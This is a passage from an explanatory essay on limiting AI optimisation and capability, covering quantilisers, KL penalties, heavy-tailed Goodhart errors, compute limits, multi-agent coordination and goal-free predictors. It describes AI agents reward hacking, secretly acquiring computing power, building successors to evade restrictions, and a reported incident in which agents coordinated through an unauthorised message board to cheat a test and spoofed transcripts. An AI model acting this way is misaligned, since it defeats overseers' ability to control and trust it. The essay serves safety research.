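A distance penalty lets the agent choose any distribution *P* over actions but charges it for moving away from the base policy *P*₀. The agent maximises

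*λ* × (expected proxy score under *P*) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now over all actions and with natural logarithms: *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀) = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*P*₀(*a*)). The number *λ* is the optimisation pressure. When *λ* is zero, the agent copies the base policy, and as *λ* grows, the agent approaches an ordinary maximiser.

Developers of language models use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward function learned from people's judgements. The base policy is the model before RLHF. Developers usually write the pressure as a penalty weight *β* = 1/*λ*, so a high *β* means low pressure.

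The best distribution gives each action a probability proportional to *P*₀(*a*) × e^(*λr*(*a*)), where *r*(*a*) is the action's score. If *r* is in dollars, each extra dollar of recorded savings multiplies an action's relative probability by e^*λ*.

For example, suppose 10% of orders under the base policy are correctly recorded as saving $2. Another 0.1% are the deal with the $17 list price, which is recorded as saving $5 but actually loses $2. The rest save nothing.

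| Pressure *λ* | Honest bargains | Rigged deals | Recorded saving per bearing | Real saving per bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | $0.21 | $0.20 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1% | $0.51 | $0.44 |
| 1 | 41% | 8% | $1.24 | $0.66 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 38% | $2.77 | $0.09 |
| 2 | 19% | 78% | $4.26 | −$1.17 |

A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 does far better from the same starting point. It makes honest bargains 99% of the time and rigged deals 1% of the time, for a real saving of $1.96. It makes both kinds of deal about ten times as likely as under the base policy, whereas the penalty increases rigged deals more because they score higher. With the penalty at *λ* = 1, rigged deals are 83 times as likely as under the base policy and honest bargains only four times as likely.

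The penalty also has to apply to a distribution over actions. *When to use quantilization* warns about agents that weigh each action's score against how common it is under the base policy and then always take the single best action. That action may have been arbitrarily rare under the base policy, so there is no limit to how much more likely a harm can become.

### What "Goldilocks' Law" proves

In the table, moderate pressure gives better results than either no pressure or a lot of it. Marklund and colleagues prove part of this pattern in their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base policy is much less useful: an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, like the untrained robot on the floor. Provided that some of these policies may really be better than others, the theorem holds for any number of bits *K* above zero, however small. There is then a proxy carrying at most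 *K* bits about the designer's preferences, and a pressure *λ* above zero, for which her expected value exceeds the contemporary value. By contrast, their Theorem 1 requires an enormous amount of information when the agent optimises without limit.

The proof builds a suitable proxy by adding unrelated random noise to a tiny fraction of the true reward. As the pressure rises from zero, the agent shifts slightly towards policies with high proxy scores. The noise pushes it in random directions that cancel out on average, while the fraction of true reward always pushes it towards better policies. The initial rate of improvement equals that fraction times the variance of true value among the base policies, averaged over the possible environments and preferences. The variance is positive because some policies may be better than others.

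The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer would need the true reward to construct it. That proxy's errors are also unrelated to what she values, unlike those in recorded savings, where the deals with the most inflated list prices tend to be bad for the firm. With some proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, any amount of optimisation pressure does harm.

The first step of the proof does apply to any proxy. Slight pressure helps if, across the base policies, higher proxy scores go with higher true value on average (formally, the expected covariance is positive). The pump-maker could test this by checking whether old orders with bigger recorded savings were also better for the firm.

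Marklund and colleagues say that constraining capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, but even with a suitable proxy, Theorem 3 doesn't give a designer that amount. It shows only that some small enough pressure *λ* helps, and with a tiny *K* the gain may be tiny too. It also concerns an average over environments, so the designer could still do badly in the one she is in.

### Deciding when to stop

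Another way to limit the pressure is early stopping, which ends training before the agent has fully learned to maximise the proxy. Marklund and colleagues see early stopping and distance penalties as ways to limit how much the agent learns about its environment. If pressure builds gradually during training, the table roughly traces that process, and the firm should stop near the third row. But the recorded saving more than doubles between the third and fourth rows while the real saving almost disappears, so the recorded saving alone would give the firm no reason to stop.

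The firm therefore needs a measurement that the agent isn't optimising. It could audit 100 orders at each stage and work out what they really saved. In this example, the audit would usually reveal the drop from 66 cents to 9, but not a disaster that happens once in ten thousand orders. Good results at low pressure also don't guarantee good results at higher pressure. *Embedded Agency* points out that some failures appear only once optimisation is powerful, including those where part of the system works against its designer.

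With a quantiliser, the firm could calculate the best *q* if it knew *k*, the average unmeasured harm per bearing under the base policy. In the example, only the rigged deals do unmeasured harm. They make up one order in a thousand and each is $7 worse than it looks, so *k* is 0.7 cents. The guarantee is the expected score minus *k*/*q*, which is $1.96 at *q* = 0.1, $1.60 at *q* = 0.01 and −$2 at *q* = 0.001.

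If there is also a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that costs the firm $1 million per bearing, *k* rises by $1 and the best guarantee comes from *q* = 1, which means copying the manager. The choice of *q* therefore depends mostly on rare events for which the firm has no data.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also takes the threshold for its quantilising agent as given. It leaves open when an agent could adjust the threshold itself as it gains experience.

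### When the proxy can be enormously wrong

The rigged deal in the table overstates the saving by $7. If the proxy's errors can be much larger, a distance penalty can fail even at very small distances. Suppose one order in a million contains a typing error in the list price, so that the ledger records a saving of $10,000. An agent that learns to produce such errors in one order in a thousand raises its average recorded saving by about $10, while diverging from the base policy by only about 0.006. If honest savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1, an agent that diverged by the same amount to bargain harder would save the firm at most 11 cents more per order.

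Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the score a policy can reach within a given divergence depends on whether the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Such errors make the scores heavy-tailed too, and then for any average score, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves that score within that divergence.

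One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. This alone adds roughly *c* to the average score, whatever *t* is. The divergence is at most about *c*/*t* times the logarithm of how rare such scores were under the base policy. When scores have a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* increases. If true value has no heavy tail, a policy this close to the base policy can't have a noticeably higher true value, so almost all of the gain in score is error.

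"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, which is that the agent ends up no better than the base policy. If the savings on one order in a thousand aren't real, the firm still receives the bearings from its other orders. The outcome is worse if whatever causes the errors also does harm.

Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty, provided that errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and that there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. They find a similar split between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for an agent that picks at random among the options above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of satisficing. This result also applies to a quantiliser as *q* shrinks, because sampling from the top fraction *q* of the base policy is the same as sampling from it above some score.

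Even light-tailed errors can make optimisation useless if they depend on true value. Suppose the ledger measures very good and very bad orders exactly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary orders that were overrated by chance, so pushing for high scores gains nothing. Kwa and colleagues think some such dependence explains why other researchers have seen true performance fall as a reward model is optimised harder.

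They also tested two reward models for language models. The first model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random text looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. The second model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model but ambiguous on random text. A search for text that the second model would overrate found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13, a very small gain for so much divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

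A designer can also limit the score directly. If the ledger never records more than $5 on one bearing, a typing error is worth no more to the agent than a rigged deal. But some goals do involve extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### How much value the principal gives up

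*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation because it expects the loss of performance to be too large for the safety gained. It argues that the restriction weakens all of an agent's planning and execution. This prediction doesn't always hold. In the bearings example, the firm still gets $1.96 of a possible $2 when *q* = 0.1.

The quantiliser gets so much because the manager already made good bargains one time in ten. If she had made them one time in 100,000, rigged deals would have been a hundred times as common as good bargains under the base policy, and no value of *q* would have made good bargains common without allowing far more rigged deals. A more extreme case is a cure for cancer that ordinary behaviour would produce once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser that is likely to find it needs a *q* of about one in a billion, and its guarantee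 then allows harms to become a billion times as likely.

The experiments in Carey's paper suggest that improving on imitation is hard in practice too. Carey used three games in which the proxy differs from what the designer wants. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finishing line but scores points for how far right it is. In another, a simulated walking robot scores points for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three games, and the quantilisers outperformed them.

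The quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players in the car and pinball games, even though pinball was the one game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. Only the robot showed a substantial improvement, at *q* = 0.01. A trained quantiliser only approximates the ideal one, and it learns from a fraction of the examples. The best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

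*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent optimises. In myopic training, the developer never adjusts the agent in response to outcomes beyond a short horizon, so the agent has no incentive to learn long-term schemes. The training does not limit how hard the agent optimises within that horizon. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined myopic training with approval feedback and avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task. If the pump-maker trained its agent this way, one order at a time, the agent would gain nothing from persuading a supplier in March to inflate the list price for June, but it could still gain from a list price that the supplier raised on the morning of the order.

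## Giving the agent less computing power

An agent with less computing power finds fewer options but still takes the highest-scoring one it finds. The firm might limit how many quotes its purchasing agent compares, give it a smaller memory or, if the agent runs on a language model, cut short its reasoning before each decision. Such limits make it harder for the agent to find honest deals as well as dishonest ones, so they protect the firm only if an agent that is worse at everything is also worse at the things that do harm.

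### How close an agent comes to its best

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* measures an agent's capability by its results, rather than by its time and memory or the number of strategies open to it. When everything the agent doesn't control is held fixed, including what other agents do, its possible responses give a range of scores. These are the agent's own scores, not the principal's. Its capability is how far up that range it gets, from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best, so an agent that falls short of the top by a fraction ε of the range has a capability of 1 − ε.

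Suppose the purchasing agent has three possible actions: an honest bargain (A), a cleverly rigged deal (B) and an ordinary order at list price (C).

| Action | Agent's score | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | −10 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A perfect agent picks B, and the principal loses 10. Suppose she knows only that her agent may fall up to 20% short of its best. It will score at least 4.8, which is 80% of the way from 0 to 6, so it may pick either A or B. Her worst case is still −10. Allowing a bigger shortfall doesn't help, because it adds to the actions the agent might take and never removes the agent's best one.

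Knowing the agent's exact capability isn't enough either. An agent that takes B four times out of five and C the rest of the time averages 4.8, so its capability is 0.8, and the principal averages −7.8. An agent that takes A 96% of the time and C otherwise also averages 4.8, but the principal averages 4.84. An agent that can't find B takes A every time, so its capability is 0.83 and the principal gets 5. This agent is slightly more capable than the first, but the principal is safe with it because the option it misses is the one that harms her.

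### Which options a limited search misses

Whether less computing power keeps the agent from finding B depends on how hard B is to find. Suppose the agent looks at quotes at random and takes the one it scores highest. One quote in ten offers A, one in a thousand offers B, and the rest offer C. The middle column below gives the principal's average result. The right-hand column gives the average when the frequencies of A and B are swapped, so that rigged deals are more common than honest bargains.

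| Quotes compared | Rigged deals rare | Rigged deals common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 | −8.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | −10.0 |
| 1,000 | −4.5 | −10.0 |

When rigged deals are rare, limiting the agent to twenty quotes works well. It finds an honest bargain but no rigged deal on 86% of orders, and a rigged deal on 2%. With a thousand quotes, it finds a rigged deal on 63% of orders. When rigged deals are common, no limit makes the agent worth using, because the principal would do better placing every order herself at list price.

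Limiting an agent's computing power protects the principal when harmful options take more searching to find than useful ones. That is plausible for a fraud that requires six steps and two accomplices, but much less so for accepting an inflated list price, which takes one phone call, when negotiating an honest discount may take a week.

### Several agents that each make small mistakes

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood are mainly interested in what happens when several principals each have an agent and the agents deal with one another. Their Theorem 1 limits how much the principals can lose on average, compared with the best average result they could have had. In simplified notation:

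loss ≤ *M* + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*_ε) + (1 − *c*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first term, *M*, grows with the misalignment between each agent and its principal. Inside the brackets, *w*\* is the best average score the agents could achieve together, and *w*₀ is their average score in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *w*_ε is the equivalent of *w*₀ for agents that may fall short by ε. The agents' collective capability, *c*, measures from 0 to 1 how well they avoid the losses that selfish behaviour would cause. *r* converts the agents' scores into the principals' units, and *R* corrects for cases where the agents' total gives some principals more or less weight than they should have.

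Individual weakness enters the bound through *w*_ε. As ε grows, more outcomes count as equilibria, so the worst of them can only get worse and the bound can only rise. The formula adds misalignment and weakness as separate terms, so neither can offset the other. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't rule out that a weaker agent does less harm in practice.

Weakness can cause severe damage. Suppose two firms buy from the same supplier. If both their agents sign a joint contract, each firm saves $100. An agent that signs when the other doesn't saves $1, one that orders separately saves 90 cents, and one that does nothing saves nothing. Signing is best whatever the other agent does, so two perfect agents sign. But if both order separately, each saves 90 cents when the most it could have saved, given what the other did, was $1, so each has a capability of 0.9 by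 the definition above. Together they have lost more than 99% of the $200 they could have saved, although each agent had exactly the same goals as its firm.

Lemma 5 of the paper generalizes the example. For any ε above zero, however small, there is a game in which perfect agents reach the ideal outcome, but agents that may fall short by ε can end up arbitrarily close to the worst one. In the example, the $1 and the 90 cents could shrink to fractions of a cent. The lemma concerns the worst case, and Sourbut and colleagues point out that many games are much more robust to small mistakes.

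Mistakes can also help. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beach road, and either road gets congested if both cars take it.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' scores | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Motorway | Beach | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Beach | Motorway | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Beach | Beach | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

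Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so two capable cars both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the first car takes the beach road by mistake one time in ten, its capability falls to 0.9 and the passengers average 2.2 and 3.3. If it makes the mistake every time, its capability is 0 and both passengers get their best possible result. The first passenger would have liked the beach road all along, but her car had the wrong preferences. This improvement is luck, and if both cars make the same mistake, the second passenger gets nothing.

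Sourbut and colleagues also tested how the principals fare in randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, including capability, but the researchers judged alignment more important than capability here because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. An alignment of 0.9 on their scale means that the agent's payoffs and the principal's have a correlation of 0.98. When their goals are that similar, it is unsurprising that a more capable agent helps its principal. The plotted results don't show how a less capable agent affects its principal when their goals are far apart.

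They ran further tests with the other measures all set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and report that the overall relationships held. But lowering all the measures together also puts the principals in conflict. At 0, one principal's gain is always another's loss, so their average payoff is the same whatever the agents do. None of these tests isolates badly misaligned agents whose principals otherwise get along, the case where weakness seems most likely to help.

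### Machines too small to count to a hundred

The best argument for less computing power comes from a different part of game theory. Suppose the pump-maker's agent will place a hundred orders with one supplier and then stop. On each order, the supplier can ship good bearings or faulty ones, and the agent can pay in full or withhold part of the payment. If both are honest, each gains $3. If both cheat, each gains $1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains $4 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating.

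In theory, repetition doesn't prevent cheating, even though either side can punish a cheat on later orders. Nobody can punish cheating on the hundredth order, so both sides will cheat on it. Honesty on the ninety-ninth then earns no reward, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. In every equilibrium both sides cheat a hundred times and earn $100 each, when they could have had $300. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that people in experiments do manage some cooperation.

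This game theorist, Abraham Neyman, had offered an explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The backward reasoning assumes that players can use any strategy. Writing out the number of possible strategies for a hundred rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Neyman limited players to strategies that a small machine, called a finite automaton, could carry out. The machine has a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action together determine its next state.

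A machine needs only two states to punish cheating. It starts in an honest state, stays there as long as the other side is honest, and switches permanently to a cheating state as soon as the other side cheats. The only profitable deviation against this machine is to be honest on the first 99 orders and cheat on the hundredth and last, which earns an extra dollar. That takes a hundred states, because the deviating machine must be in a different state on each order. If it returned to an earlier state while the other side stayed honest, it would repeat what it did the last time it was in that state, and so would remain honest forever.

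A machine with 99 states can delay cheating only until the ninety-ninth order. If it cheats then, it gains $1, but the supplier punishes it on the last order and it loses $2. So if neither side has more than 99 states, neither can earn more by cheating than by staying honest, and each earns $300.

Neyman's result can hold even when the limits on machine size are very large, because an equilibrium can require both players to remember a long, arbitrary sequence of moves, which uses up the states they would need for counting. He assumes that each player picks the best machine for its purposes from all those of the permitted size. He therefore limits the strategies a player can carry out, but not the thinking that goes into choosing one. This makes the result less useful to someone who wants to restrict an AI agent, because an agent on a slower computer may choose badly.

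Using small machines makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two machines that cheat every time are also in equilibrium. The principal also may not want her agent to cooperate so well with its trading partners. Suppose the supplier inflates a list price in return for an order, and the agent places the order in return for an inflated discount. Each relies on the other to keep its side of the bargain, and if neither can count to a hundred, that arrangement can last too.

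Such cooperation may also not last when strategies change over time. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's simulation of evolving strategies to limits on which strategies could take part. In Nachbar's own simulations of the game with a fixed end, exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

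### When only one side is limited

A firm can reduce its own agent's computing power but not its supplier's. Suppose the agent has ten states and uses the two-state punishment policy, while the supplier can count without limit. The supplier ships sound bearings 99 times and a faulty batch at the end, earning $301, while the agent earns $297.

The agent can't do better, because with ten states it would have to start cheating by the tenth order and would then earn $1 an order for the rest of the game. So the supplier exploits the agent only once, and the firm still earns far more than the $100 it would get if both sides could count. Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, has a more general result. As games get longer, almost any division of the gains that leaves each player at least what it could secure for itself becomes possible in equilibrium. This requires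 only that the size of one of the two machines grow more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game.

One-sided weakness does more harm when the last order is large. If the supplier can wait to cheat until a final $2 million order, the gains from a hundred honest orders may not make up for the loss.

In some dealings, whatever one side wins the other loses. Neyman's survey uses matching pennies as an example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. Someone who chooses at random breaks even on average. A machine with *n* states can do nearly as well by picking a random sequence of *n* moves in advance and repeating it. There are 2^*n* such sequences, and an opponent with far fewer states can prepare for only a few of them.

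Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the larger machine gains almost nothing in the long run unless it is exponentially larger. If the smaller machine has *n* states, an opponent with rather more than 2^*n* states can test one guess after another about how the smaller machine behaves until a guess fits, and it wins every round from then on. So when two agents' interests are directly opposed, having half the opponent's memory is only a slight disadvantage, though an agent with almost no memory can lose everything.

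### When less memory changes nothing

Giving the agent less memory may make no difference to the principal. In *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021) simulated Bengt Holmström's standard model of delegation, in which the principal can't see how hard the agent works. She sees only the outcome, which is the agent's effort plus luck, and pays the agent a share of it.

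The simulation ran for 20 periods. In each one, the principal compared her previous target for the agent's effort with two random alternatives, chose the most profitable, and set the agent's share accordingly. The agent then put in whatever effort suited it best. Neither knew how good their luck would be on average, so both estimated it from the periods they could remember. The agent could work out the actual luck in each period, but the principal had to guess it by subtracting the effort she had asked for from the outcome.

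Reinwald and colleagues gave the principal and the agent memories of one, three, five or unlimited periods, and combined these with three levels of volatility in luck. They ran each of the 48 combinations 700 times. The principal's payoff was close to the best possible and about the same in all of them. Changing the agent's memory had no significant effect on either side's payoff. Changing the principal's memory did affect the agent's payoff, because a better-informed principal offered the agent a larger share. The agent got between about 20% and 60% less than under Holmström's ideal contract. In *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (2021), the same team compared three-period memories with unlimited ones and found the same pattern.

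These simulations don't show that a principal can cut her agent's memory without any downside, because the memory held only past luck. The agent still knew its own costs and options perfectly and still chose the effort that was best for itself. The model's equations also imply that an error in the agent's estimate of luck changes its effort by at most about a quarter as much. The restriction therefore barely affected the cause of the principal's problem, which is that the agent can choose its own effort unseen. The effect could be much larger if the purchasing agent forgot which suppliers had agreed to rig a price.

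### Limited agents that pool their work

So far, the agents have not shared what they find. Suppose the firm has fifty agents and lets each one compare twenty quotes and tell the others about the best deals it finds. Together they compare a thousand quotes. If rigged deals are rare and every agent can use the best deal found, the principal's average result in the search example falls from 4.2 to −4.5, even though every agent has obeyed its limit.

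Machines can count together in the same way. Seven machines with two states each, "off" and "on", can form a binary counter with 128 combinations of states. The first switches after every order, and each of the others switches whenever the one before it goes from on to off. Together they can count to a hundred, though each is far too small to do so alone, as long as each can detect when the one before it switches. Neyman's argument for honesty then fails, because the group can wait until the last order to cheat.

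One reason developers combine limited agents is that many jobs are too big for a single agent. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Commonly, a supervising agent splits a job into parts, hands them to other agents and puts their answers together. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that limited context windows then create private information, which is whatever an agent has read but not passed on to its supervisor. They consider this harmless as long as the agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals. If the agents don't, smaller windows are likely to make the problem worse, because the job has to be split among more agents and the supervisor sees a smaller part of what each one saw.

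In July 2026, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running them on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to pool their work and coordinate the attack over several days.

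According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the board, even though each ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Within four hours they had a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days researching together how to make the scoring system accept the cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so a developer can't rely on the agents' own records to find out whether they are working together.

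OpenAI had isolated these agents but had not deprived them of computing power, so the incident doesn't test how weak agents behave. It is still relevant because any limit on individual agents assumes that they act separately. A developer who calculates that one agent can't do much harm with its available time and memory has to redo the calculation for 1,200 agents communicating through a message board.

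The pump-maker could forbid its fifty agents from exchanging messages. That would restore the average of 4.2 in the search example, as long as the ban held. But when one agent found an honest supplier with excellent prices, the other forty-nine would have to find that supplier on their own.

### Whether an agent gains from more computing power

An agent acting alone may also try to get around its computing limit by renting a server or persuading someone to give it a larger budget. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it would use the extra computing power.

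In the search example, the agent always gains from being able to look at more quotes. When rigged deals are rare, its average score rises from 4.4 with twenty quotes to 5.6 with a thousand, while the principal's result falls by almost nine points. A tighter limit gives the agent a stronger motive to escape it. An agent that may look at only one quote averages 0.5, so it would gain 3.9 points from being able to look at twenty. By contrast, a longer memory did not benefit the agent in the simulations by Reinwald and colleagues, and a somewhat larger machine brings it almost no benefit in matching pennies.

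Over the hundred orders, extra computing power helps the agent only while the supplier doesn't know about it, because the supplier reacts to what it believes about the agent. If the supplier can count and knows that the agent can't, the agent earns $297. If the agent openly acquires enough computing power to count as well, the backward reasoning applies again, both sides cheat from the first order and the agent earns only $100. If it acquires the same power in secret, the supplier goes on shipping sound bearings until the last order, so the agent can cheat on the ninety-ninth order and earn $299.

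## Removing particular abilities and kinds of knowledge

Giving the purchasing agent a slower computer makes it worse at honest haggling as well as at fraud. A more selective restriction removes a particular ability or piece of knowledge, such as which suppliers would agree to rig a list price. This protects the firm only if the harmful plans depend on what was removed, the job doesn't, and the agent can't get it back.

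### Small jobs with a definite end

One restriction is to remove the agent's reason to plan far ahead. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Each task can be completed with a bounded amount of effort, and further effort adds no value. "Get 500 sound bearings to the factory by Friday for at most $9 each" is a bounded task, while "Maximise savings" is unbounded because the agent can always press another supplier for a lower price.

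An agent whose job ends on Friday gains nothing from a favour that a supplier will return in June, and neither does an agent that has had myopic training. Arbital's article lists other advantages. The agent can stop and ask questions, it needs only as much power as the task requires, and its users may find it easier to describe one job done safely than everything they value. According to the article, this approach would probably reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" for the most advanced systems.

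People now have to do the long-range planning. Someone must notice, for example, that a run of good Fridays has left the firm dependent on a single supplier. In the discussion below the article, a critic argues that asking people about every medium-term and long-term decision soon becomes impractical, especially if they need help from other AI systems that also have to ask people. The critic would have the agent predict the user's instructions and ask only occasionally. Most wrong predictions would be harmless, because even an agent with a crude model of people would predict that they won't order their own deaths.

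The reply is that a powerful search for plans may find one the user would approve by mistake. An agent that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large ones may be much easier to build than one that predicts everything people would object to. Neither side has experiments that settle this. In both versions, a short task can still go wrong within its deadline, for example if bad steel can pass the firm's tests.

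### An agent that doesn't model its overseers

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that understands materials and machines extremely well but models minds only in ways its designers have approved. ("Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders.) Such an AI would struggle to manipulate its programmers because it couldn't predict how they would react. The restriction also addresses the worries that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious and that an AI might start reasoning about distant superintelligences.

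To enforce a ban on modelling humans, designers need a reliable way to tell when the AI is trying to do so, including when it models something that humans partly affect. For a purchasing agent, such things include steel prices, delivery dates and the time an approval takes. If the ban covers all of these, the agent can't make sensible purchases. A narrower rule might allow models of suppliers but not of the manager. But salespeople and managers both skim long documents on Friday afternoons, and an agent that has learned this about one group can apply it to the other. The ban is therefore much better suited to an AI that designs turbine blades than to one that negotiates.

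Arbital concedes that the restriction is very severe and rules out some obvious ways for an AI to learn what people want. One commenter doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine a system that is under control until it starts thinking about people, and says such a system must have a deeper fault that will cause trouble elsewhere. The commenter is probably right about the deeper fault, but people restrict an agent because they suspect a fault they can't find or repair.

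### No self-modification and no successors

A firm that leaves out an ability doesn't want the agent to restore it. Arbital suggests that a mind-blind agent, one that doesn't model people, could be a system that doesn't improve itself and uses algorithms people already know. Human monitors would approve each new subject before the agent could model it. The agent must also not build models of people outside itself, so the ban extends to creating other agents. The monitors' workload could be enormous, since an agent might ask to model a new aspect of human behaviour every second.

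This ban prevents little harm by itself. Its purpose is to keep other restrictions in force. For example, an agent that is banned from making commitments could evade that restriction by building a successor that is free to make them. Similarly, an agent that has never seen the audit calendar could write a small program to forecast how long approvals take, and the program would reconstruct most of the calendar even though the agent hadn't changed itself.

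Denying an agent access to its own parameters is an easy way to stop it from altering them. A ban on self-modification is harder to define for notes, templates and spreadsheet macros, all of which change what the agent will do later. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists many ways in which systems learn better when they make choices about their own learning, such as which data to study, how long to compute and how to design their own networks. A strict ban gives up all of those gains.

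### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further and proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and would predict what agents do without being an agent itself. The nonprofit LawZero published a formal version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues.

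The design starts by recording most text in the training data as something that somebody said. A brochure that promises ten years of wear becomes "the supplier claimed in May that these bearings last ten years". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as established facts. Lies and expressions of desire thus become evidence for the predictor to explain, and training pushes it less towards imitating them.

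The predictor then learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given that evidence. Its training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of its predictions never influence the training. If a forecast of a steel shortage causes one by setting off panic buying, the training does not reward the predictor for being right.

Separate code queries the predictor and determines how its answers are used. It also uses the predictor as a guardrail, by having it estimate how much an answer or action would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with doing nothing. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a software patch, where the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs a vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness.

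Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. The theorem assumes this rarity, though, and does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper also gives only requirements for converting text into records, not a finished algorithm.

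A system that uses a safe predictor can still be unsafe. If the firm's code queries the predictor for the offer that will record the largest saving and then accepts that offer, the predictor may correctly name the deal with the $17 list price. The firm has then rebuilt its original purchasing agent. The guardrail would stop the deal if someone had told it to check whether the firm will pay more than its previous price of $10. This is better than a ledger that can't represent the question, but someone still has to think to ask it.

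### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Experiments can test whether developers can remove knowledge from a language model without damaging the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They were worried about people misusing the models, not about the models' own goals. They tested the models with a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

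They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model saw unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a short final stage. The weak filter also removed all flagged documents in the main stage, but in the final stage it removed only those that a second program selected, about 5% of the documents. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

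O'Brien and colleagues discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested each option separately so the model couldn't compare them. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

| Training data | Biology questions, options shown | Biology questions, answers tested separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
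| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

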